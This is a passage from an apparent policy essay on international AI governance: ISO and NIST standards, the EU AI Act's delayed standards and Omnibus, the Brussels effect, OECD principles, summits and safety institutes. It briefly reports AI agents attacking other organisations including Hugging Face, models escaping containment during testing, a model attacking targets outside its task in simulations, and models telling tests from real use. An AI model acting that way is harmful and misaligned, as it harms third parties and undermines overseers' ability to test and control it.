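His main caveat was that market pressure weakens as an activity gets further from a sale. Customers may demand a reliable product, but they have little reason to ask how a laboratory conducts basic research, so a safety standard for research would need deliberate promotion. The WTO rules would not help either, because they apply to products and the processes that affect them, and they let governments depart from international standards for urgent reasons of safety or national security. He also expected AI standards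 to become more political, as 5G standards had, so he advised people to get involved early.

### ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42, the international committee that Cihon thought most promising, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. To meet the standard, they must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit themselves and correct what they find. An outside firm can then certify them.

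Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so at least one frontier developer has adopted the standard. The certificate shows that Anthropic has procedures for managing AI, but not that any particular model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

The standard had less success with European law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or policing, to run a quality management system. The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose and ruled it unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO management standards treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to other people.

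This was an early test of whether a major regulator would adopt the international text, and the EU wrote its own. The Commission had a good reason, but its decision weakens the argument that a norm agreed at ISO will pass into national laws almost automatically.

### The American framework

In the United States, Congress told NIST, the federal standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. It groups the work into four functions: govern (set responsibilities), map (identify the context and risks), measure, and manage. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

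One passage in the NIST framework goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, advising organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. AI safety researchers had tried to influence the framework. In 2022 Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues published guidance on how NIST could address catastrophic risks, and in 2023 a group at Berkeley that included Barrett adapted the finished framework to general-purpose models. NIST took comments from anyone, which made this one of the easiest opportunities of the period to influence AI governance. It is hard to tell whether the framework would have included the passage on catastrophic risk without these researchers.

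NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, as Biden's executive order had requested. The profile lists 12 risks, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and suggests actions for each. A year later, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework. That instruction had little to do with catastrophic risk, but it confirmed that a new administration could order changes to the text for political reasons.

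State laws gave NIST's framework some legal force. Colorado's AI law of 2024 and Texas's of 2025 both offered a legal defence, under certain conditions, to companies that followed NIST's guidance. NIST itself would still not penalise a company that ignored the advice to stop dangerous development.

### Europe's missing standards

The AI Act gave standards much more legal weight. It states duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

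CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission formally requested standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and asked for them by 30 April 2025. JTC 21 missed that date, and its work continued into 2026.

The difficulty arose partly because the committee started work before legislators had finished the law, and the European Commission had to issue a revised request in 2025. In February of that year, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. The Commission later said it was "concerned by the delay" and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

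The delay then became the official reason for changing the law:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with most high-risk duties due to apply on 2 August 2026 |
| April 2025 | The original deadline for the standards passes |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk duties until standards and other support are ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |
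| March 2026 | Parliament and the member states both settle on fixed dates instead |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a deal after a nine-hour session |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus takes effect, six days before the old deadline |
| 14 October 2026 | The first harmonised standard for the Act takes legal effect |

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the aim was to have standards and guidelines in place first and not to back down from the rules, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

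Missing standards did not make the postponement legally necessary. Companies may use other means to show that they comply, and the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so. But without standards, companies would have had to guess what the authorities would accept, and some providers of biometric systems would have needed approval from an outside body. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) notes that several countries were also late in appointing these bodies and national regulators. The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

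Lobbying also contributed to the delay. TRT World cites reports that large American and European technology companies had pressed Brussels to ease the rules, and that Washington had raised concerns. The late standards gave supporters of a delay an argument that even defenders of the AI Act found hard to reject. Critics of the Act were still dissatisfied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postponed what she saw as excessive demands on high-risk systems without reducing them.

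The delay will let some systems escape the rules for longer. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), operators of high-risk systems already in service on the new dates are covered by the Act only if those systems later undergo significant design changes, although the position of public authorities is unclear. A company can therefore install a hiring tool in 2027 and keep using it largely outside these rules. Preparation also slowed. A Norwegian member of JTC 21 wrote in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* that compliance teams were putting away their plans and people were asking whether to cancel training.

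The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, where the Commission had rejected the ISO text. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026, five years after JTC 21 began. The Commission cited the standard in October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules would have applied for ten weeks without any harmonised standard. The standard on risk management, which matters more for safety, was still a draft out for comment in May 2026.

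### Whether standards reached frontier AI

The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models they are built on. A frontier model could fall under the standards as part of a hiring tool, but the standards would not cover its ability to help with a cyberattack. For the largest models, the EU relies on a separate code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the code's requirement that developers assign people to oversee, own, monitor and independently check the most serious risks.

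Standards also examine different things from the tests that companies and governments run on frontier models.

| | What it examines | Who sets the limit on danger | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The organisation | An outside certifier, if the organisation wants a certificate |
| NIST's framework | How an organisation finds, measures and handles risks | The organisation | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it |
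| EN 18286 | The quality management of a provider of high-risk AI | EU law, in general terms | Usually the provider, supervised by national authorities |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon | The company | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| British and American government institutes | What a model can do and whether its safeguards hold | Nobody; the institutes report what they find | Government staff, usually with the company's agreement |

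A company could hold every available certificate and still release a model that does badly in a government test. When Britain's institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task, no international standard set a limit on how often a model could do this.

Cihon was largely right about what such rules would contain. The companies' safety frameworks resemble the first standard he sketched, with levels of danger and precautions for each. But because the companies wrote them, rather than a standards body, each company can rewrite its own, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Cihon had allowed for developers working out a standard first and transferring it to ISO later, but nobody had completed that transfer for dangerous capabilities by the end of 2026. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still used his 2019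 description of international AI standards as dealing mainly with market efficiency and ethics.

Few people from the safety field appear to have joined the committees. Koen Holtman, an AI alignment researcher, and SaferAI, a French non-profit, took part in JTC 21's work on European standards. A full count is impossible because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' employers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, identified just over half of the members as working for companies or consultancies. The European Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. The two figures may be compatible if some consultants called themselves independent. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards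 for AI*, 2026).

The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, trade unions and the environment in standards work. The consumer body, ANEC, receives about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI, and has experts in every JTC 21 working group. Open Philanthropy could have funded a similar presence for AI safety for much less than it gave CSET. AI safety experts might have improved the European standards, but the Commission's request did not cover frontier models, so they would also have needed to influence the request before May 2023.

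## European regulation as a global standard

Nearly all the leading AI developers were American or Chinese, so anyone who wanted to make advanced AI safer through EU regulation had to explain how it would reach them. The usual answer was the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies may follow the rules everywhere because running two versions of a product is more trouble than it is worth (the de facto effect), or other governments may copy them (the de jure effect). Either way, a good EU rule could also protect people outside the EU.

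The standard example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) recounts that Apple and Google adopted the GDPR's standards worldwide, and that the law inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

### The argument for working in Brussels

In 2019 Stefan Torges of the Effective Altruism Foundation listed ways Europe might affect advanced AI. European authorities had direct legal power over DeepMind, which is based in London, and over American companies that sold in Europe. They might also set an example for other states, use their seats in international bodies, or take sides between the United States and China. Torges thought the direct powers mattered more, but he was lukewarm about the whole list. He thought the best reason to work on European policy was probably personal fit, since foreigners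 can't take many US government jobs, and he called the more general reasons "fairly weak". Britain left the EU in January 2020, so DeepMind's headquarters were no longer in a member state.

By 2022 supporters of this work had a fuller argument, with four premises:

- EU rules will affect how advanced AI turns out, at least in the places where they apply.
- People can change those rules for the better.
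- The rules will spread around the world through the Brussels effect.
- If all of this is true, people who want AI to go well should try to improve the rules.

The list leaves out a comparison that the conclusion needs. Even if EU rules matter, can improve and will spread, someone could still do more good in Washington. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Siegmann and GovAI's head of policy, Anderljung, examined whether the rules would spread, which was the premise the pair were least sure of. They also recognised that bad rules can spread as easily as good ones, and were only about 75 per cent confident that a stronger Brussels effect was desirable.

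One forum comment, *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, suggested that EU policy might matter even without the Brussels effect, because there might turn out to be three to ten important developers, and some of them might well be European.

### Five conditions, tested on a frontier model

Bradford's theory sets five conditions for the effect, and frontier models meet some of them much better than others.

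Market size matters because companies will adopt EU rules only if they have too many European customers to give up. The EU has about 450 million people, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell there. But a developer that keeps its best model for its own research has no customers to lose over that model.

The EU must also have the regulatory capacity to write and enforce technical rules. Its enforcement against large technology companies has been slow. The Commission has supervised the biggest online platforms under another law, the Digital Services Act, since April 2023. It has made 20 preliminary findings of a breach but has fined only three companies, for a total of €870 million, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission replies that its decisions have to stand up in court.

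Companies will carry EU rules abroad only if those rules are stricter than the rules elsewhere. EU rules are still stricter than US federal law, although California and New York now also have laws on frontier AI.

For European rules to become a global standard, companies must be unable to escape them by moving, a condition Bradford calls inelasticity. A developer gains little by moving its offices or data centres, because the AI Act applies to what it sells in Europe. But it can withhold a product from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with its multimodal Llama models, blaming unpredictable regulation.

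Finally, the product must be hard to split into a European version and a version for everyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed to the cost of "early forking", which means changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two products. Hardly any company would train a frontier model twice to satisfy one regulator, so if a European rule makes a developer test a model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights from theft, people everywhere benefit. But a company can switch on labels, notices and filters for European users alone. Under this theory, the effect should therefore be strongest for the rules that matter most to catastrophic risk, as long as the developer wants to sell the model in Europe.

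*EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI*, a 2022 forum post, based an objection on that qualification. It argued that the strength of the effect depends on how AI develops. In a slow, continuous take-off, models are products that improve gradually, and developers have reason to follow European rules to keep access to the market. If a faster take-off suddenly gives one developer an enormous advantage, the revenue it would lose in Europe may seem trivial. The post applied the same reasoning to governments, which would leave the Union only if unregulated AI was worth more to them than membership.

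### The forecasts of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the AI Act. They were most confident about large American companies selling "high-risk" systems, which they said made up an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They considered medical devices and some systems for managing workers better candidates than credit scoring and government uses, which were poor ones because their markets differ more from region to region. They thought a Brussels effect more likely than a Washington or Beijing one, partly because the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws.

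In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler expected a more limited effect. According to Crum's summary, he reasoned that companies would differ greatly in how far they could get round the requirements, separate their European business from the rest, or lobby for mild enforcement. Engler and Anderljung later debated the question in interface's *Panel Discussion*.

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so nobody can yet say who was right about them. The first real test has come from general-purpose models, which were a side issue in 2022. Siegmann and Anderljung wrote that these models "may also experience a de facto effect" and that legislators might add requirements for them.

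### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It classed software for screening job applicants as high-risk but not spam filters, so a model that could do both had no obvious place. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied since 2021 for the law to cover such models. Member states added them to their version of the text during 2022 and agreed on that version six days after ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament wrote its own requirements for "foundation models" in June 2023.

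That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with self-regulation, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral. The forum commenter had been right that European developers might matter, but in this negotiation they mainly gave the three governments a reason to seek weaker rules.

In December 2023, negotiators agreed on two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their models' training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the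 threshold in Biden's executive order.

The Future of Life Institute probably helped keep general-purpose AI under discussion, but its influence is hard to separate from ChatGPT's. Member states were already drafting clauses on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed. The duties for the largest models were added later, when ChatGPT was well known to legislators.

### The code of practice

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. Anderljung, who had predicted in 2022 that the quality of EU rules would matter to the whole world, was a vice-chair of another.

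People from the field also advise on enforcement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, chairs the Commission's scientific panel. Its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, whom Siegmann and Anderljung thanked for comments on their report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists both as speakers at a November meeting on how the Act's advisory bodies could work together.

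The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that don't sign it can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers were not on the list.

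Much of the safety chapter turns companies' existing promises into conditions for legal compliance. Signatories must publish or maintain a safety framework, report serious incidents and, in most cases, let outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. xAI also signed the chapter, although it had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. The Omnibus left these duties in place.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

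The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

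OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three weeks before those powers took effect. On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The number of recipients is uncertain, but the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web put it above thirty in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their additional duties. Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, said in November that all the main companies had answered, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

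On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time about their agents' attacks on other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission's information was incomplete and it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She suspected that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The reporting duty had worked poorly, although without it the Commission would have had to rely on the press alone.

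Whether the Act applies to these incidents is also disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape while a developer is still testing them. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The most worrying models are often unreleased, and on that reading the law would apply to them only after containment had failed, which a court may not accept either.

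As of early December, the Commission had announced no fine and no formal proceedings under the Act against a model developer. Virkkunen described an investigation as a possible later step, although some newspapers called the questions an investigation. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, asked the Commission to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. It also criticised the fact that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for staff who could verify claims about computing power and test results.

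### What companies changed

Before the Commission could impose fines, large developers did little to meet their duty to publish summaries of their training data. Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of the campaign group Open Future found that some had published only a paragraph or two, far less than the law required, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. By August 2026, OpenAI said it was publishing the summaries. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* adds that Anthropic announced text watermarks for future Claude models to comply with the Act, and that Google and Meta promised watermarking and transparency tools. Microsoft said it had changed its internal governance and risk management.

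These changes suggest that the prospect of fines had more effect than the duty alone. Most of the changes concern labels and disclosure, which a company could in principle limit to Europe, although a published summary is available to readers everywhere. Some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services or making special versions for Europe, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times.

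There is less evidence that European rules have changed how companies handle dangerous capabilities worldwide. Virkkunen says the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. That gives Anthropic and OpenAI another reason to admit evaluators in autumn 2026, alongside Amodei's essay, the White House accord and California's lawsuit. No company is publicly known to have delayed or redesigned a frontier model worldwide because of European safety rules.

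### The survey of 2,973 companies

The most cited evidence of a Brussels effect comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collects companies' disclosures about their use of AI. The main report on these data is the Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). The data come from public documents and companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*.

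The headline finding was that 47 per cent of the companies citing the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. The other percentages in Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, show how few companies that is:

| Group | Share of the group above | Companies, approximately | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies studied | | 2,973 | 100% |
| Have a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 386 | 13% |
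| Cite the AI Act in it | 53% | 205 | 7% |
| Have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 | 3% |

American companies make up 35 per cent of the last group, or about 34 companies. The Foundation called the effect visible and significant but "not yet broad-based".

The Act applies to any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU, or whose systems' output affects people there, so it can bind companies headquartered elsewhere. Hajdari's article explains this, but opens by stating that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. Many of the 96 companies may cite the Act because it binds them, which is ordinary compliance by an exporter. Evidence of a de facto Brussels effect would have to show that they also apply European rules to customers outside the EU, which citing the Act does not show.

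Citing the law is also much easier than following it. Only 12.4 per cent of companies in the whole sample had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

### Which countries copied the law

Governments have copied the AI Act less than they copied the GDPR. In a 2025 comparison of countries, Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, while Peru had passed two laws that echoed the European model but had little enforcement power. Several countries have acted since, and her comparison leaves out the American states, whose laws Siegmann and Anderljung thought might shape federal ones.

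| Country | What it did | Resemblance to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Began adopting the Act itself | Complete, but Norway belongs to the EU's single market |
| Peru | Passed a law in 2023 and detailed rules in 2025 | Close: forbidden and high-risk uses |
| Brazil | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024; the lower house had not voted by the end of 2025 | Close, though lobbying weakened some high-risk rules |
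| Canada | Its bill lapsed in January 2025 | Close, but never became law |
| Vietnam | Passed a law in December 2025, in force from March 2026 | Partial: levels of risk |
| Kazakhstan | Passed a law in November 2025 | Partial: levels of risk and some forbidden uses |
| South Korea | Its law took effect in January 2026 | Partial: similar terms, no compulsory outside inspection |
| Japan | Passed a law in May 2025 to promote AI | Slight: no penalties |
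| Britain, Singapore, New Zealand, Switzerland | Relied on existing laws, guidance or narrow changes | Slight |
| China | Has regulated generative AI since August 2023 | Slight: its rules came before the final Act |

Most of these countries borrowed the EU's idea of sorting AI by risk, which does little to control frontier models. South Korea's highest fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), while the EU law allows fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. For its most powerful models, South Korea chose the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's executive order over the EU's lower one. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy EU rules, but noted that China's existing regulations left less room to do so.

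CEPA gives several explanations for the lack of imitators. The AI Act is complicated even for European lawyers, it makes companies pay for assessments before they can sell, and the EU passed it before international bodies had agreed on an approach. Many governments also expect more benefit than harm from AI. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank critical of the EU's approach, adds that countries often copy EU laws in response to European power, so copying is weak evidence that they agree with the rules.

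Crum expected regulators to watch one another and borrow what seemed to work, a more mutual process than the Brussels effect. The EU has also borrowed some ideas. Companies had written safety frameworks before these became part of the code of practice, and Biden's order included a threshold based on training computation before EU negotiators agreed on theirs.

Bologa thought a serious accident might still make the European model attractive, because politicians would want a finished law to copy. Australia, which she had listed among the countries relying on existing law, is the first partial test of this prediction. The main duties in the law it announced in November 2026 are all in the EU's code, but a drafter could have taken much the same list from California or from the companies' own promises.

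The Commission does not seem to expect its law to spread unaided. According to Uuk, Virkkunen said in November that the Commission was seeking common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

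## International principles, summits and safety institutes

The G20, one of the bodies through which Virkkunen hoped to agree on common rules, had endorsed principles for AI in June 2019. The text came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, which had adopted it a month earlier with the support of its 36 members and six other countries (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania).

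OECD recommendations have no legal force, but supporters expected the AI principles to become law. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines were a precedent, having shaped privacy laws in Europe, Asia and the United States. The OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, said the AI principles would be "a global reference point for trustworthy AI". People who worried about advanced AI also hoped that shared principles would lead to institutions that could manage a dangerous competition between states.

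Peter Cihon, who had made the case for technical standards, and two co-authors warned in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that it is hard for an international body to both secure wide participation and write strict rules. It can sign up almost every state if it asks little of them, but stricter demands may drive away the states that matter most.

### The OECD principles and their definition of AI

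The OECD's five AI principles call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights, is transparent, is secure and safe, and has someone accountable for it. The OECD also made five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and worker training. The G20, which includes China and Russia, supported the principles but only took note of the recommendations.

The 2019 text says that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", and leaves each government to decide what is unreasonable. A revision in May 2024 added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, but the revised text does not require governments to check whether a developer can do this.

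The OECD's definition of an AI system had much more success, because legislators needed one and this one was ready.

| Text | Whose objectives | How the system works | Outputs it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Can "make" the outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | "human-defined objectives" | The same, plus steps from perceiving an environment to proposing an action | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
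| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | The same, with some autonomy as part of the definition | The same four |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Can "infer from the input it receives" how to generate outputs | None |

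The 2023 changes to the OECD's definition of AI help it cover modern systems. "Implicit objectives" covers aims that a model learns from its training data without anyone writing them down. "Infers" separates AI from software that follows fixed rules, and "content" brings in chatbots and image generators. Colorado's 2024 law and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, use nearly the same words.

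The OECD published its revised definition of an AI system while EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act, and they adopted it almost unchanged. The OECD had also borrowed from the EU, since the Commission's 2021 draft already listed "content" among the outputs of an AI system. In the United States, Biden's order of October 2023 and Trump's AI order of January 2025 both used the definition in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, so the OECD's wording survived the change of government, although many other policies did not.

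This is the best evidence that a non-binding international text can become law, though only the part defining which systems a law covers did so. The duties that the EU and California place on frontier developers depend on other tests, chiefly the amount of computing power used in training, and none of these came from the OECD principles.

### The Global Partnership on AI

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give governments an agreed account of climate science. The United States at first objected that the panel might lead to excessive regulation. It joined in May 2020, after American officials had come to see the group as a way for democracies to counter China's influence.

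The Global Partnership on AI began work the next month with 14 countries and the EU as members. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported expert groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The groups ran projects and wrote reports but did not produce a regular assessment of AI that governments treated as authoritative. Catastrophic risk was a small part of their work.

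Membership of the Global Partnership on AI had nearly doubled by 2023. But when governments wanted an IPCC-style report on advanced AI that November, they asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it rather than the Partnership, which had existed for three years. In July 2024 the Partnership merged its work with that of the OECD, whose principles it was meant to put into practice. The combined body kept the Partnership's name and had 44 members.

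### Four summits

That request came from the first AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak's government held at Bletchley Park. About 150 people attended, including the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, a Chinese vice-minister and the heads of the leading AI companies. The summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Several Western governments and companies also agreed that governments should help test new models before release, but China did not join that agreement.

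| Summit | Who signed the main text | Position of the US, Britain and China | Money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three signed | Britain tripled its planned spending on public AI computing to £300 million |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | US and Britain signed; China attended the ministers' session but did not sign | £8.5 million in British safety research grants |
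| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies | China signed; US and Britain refused | $400 million for a foundation for public-interest AI; €109 billion of investment in France; an EU plan to raise €200 billion |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations at first | All three signed | More than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, by the Indian government's count |

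The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion to safety as official themes, but companies there also made the most specific promises of the series, to publish safety frameworks. France then called its meeting the AI Action Summit and invited more than 1,000 people to discuss jobs, culture, energy use and investment as well as safety. India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, called its own the AI Impact Summit and ran a large public exhibition alongside it. In New Delhi, companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

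Most participating countries have no frontier developer, so they had good reason to ask for access to AI and a share of the profits. The hosts also wanted investment. As Cihon and his co-authors might have expected, the later declarations had more signatories and committed them to less on catastrophic risk. Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity.

The United States explained its refusal to sign in Paris mainly through a speech by Vice-President JD Vance. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also criticised European digital rules and cautioned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. Britain agreed with much of the declaration but said it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The two governments'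 objections were nearly opposite, since Britain wanted a more serious text on security and the United States wanted fewer rules.

A year later both signed the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and did not commit the United States to much. The American government signed it even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

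### What outlasted the summits

The Bletchley summit's most lasting product is the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, by 96 experts, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Experts nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations advise Bengio and his writers. The report summarizes the evidence but makes no policy recommendations. The second edition warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring.

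The United States supported the report's first edition but not the second. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so the report depends heavily on one government. Its effect on policy is hard to trace. The clearest connection is through Bengio, who also led part of the work on the EU's code of practice.

The summits also produced government safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In November 2024, institutes or government offices from nine countries and the EU formed a network in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair. Members have since tested models together, comparing how the same test performs in different languages and with AI agents. These comparisons are useful because a result means little if two laboratories get different answers from the same test.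 The network cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and China is not a member.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network survived the arrival of a hostile administration in Washington much as the American institute did, by presenting itself as a technical service.

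The newest body is a United Nations scientific panel of 40 experts, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 along with a yearly dialogue among governments. The dialogue's first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel is to summarise research without telling governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

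Canada and France wanted a single international scientific report on AI. There are now two, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, supports neither.

### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments had talked about AI before 2026. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open talks, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the former CSET fellow, co-led the American delegation. The meeting ended without a joint statement, and no second round followed. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

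The 2026 US-China talks on AI grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for a summit, with trade and AI on the agenda (The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026)). Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The agenda for that round also included tariff cuts and a new trade council.

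Trump and Xi then announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. They match closely, except that the American text uses Trump's term "super intelligence", and the US promises the next exchange "by November 2026" while China promises it "in November 2026".

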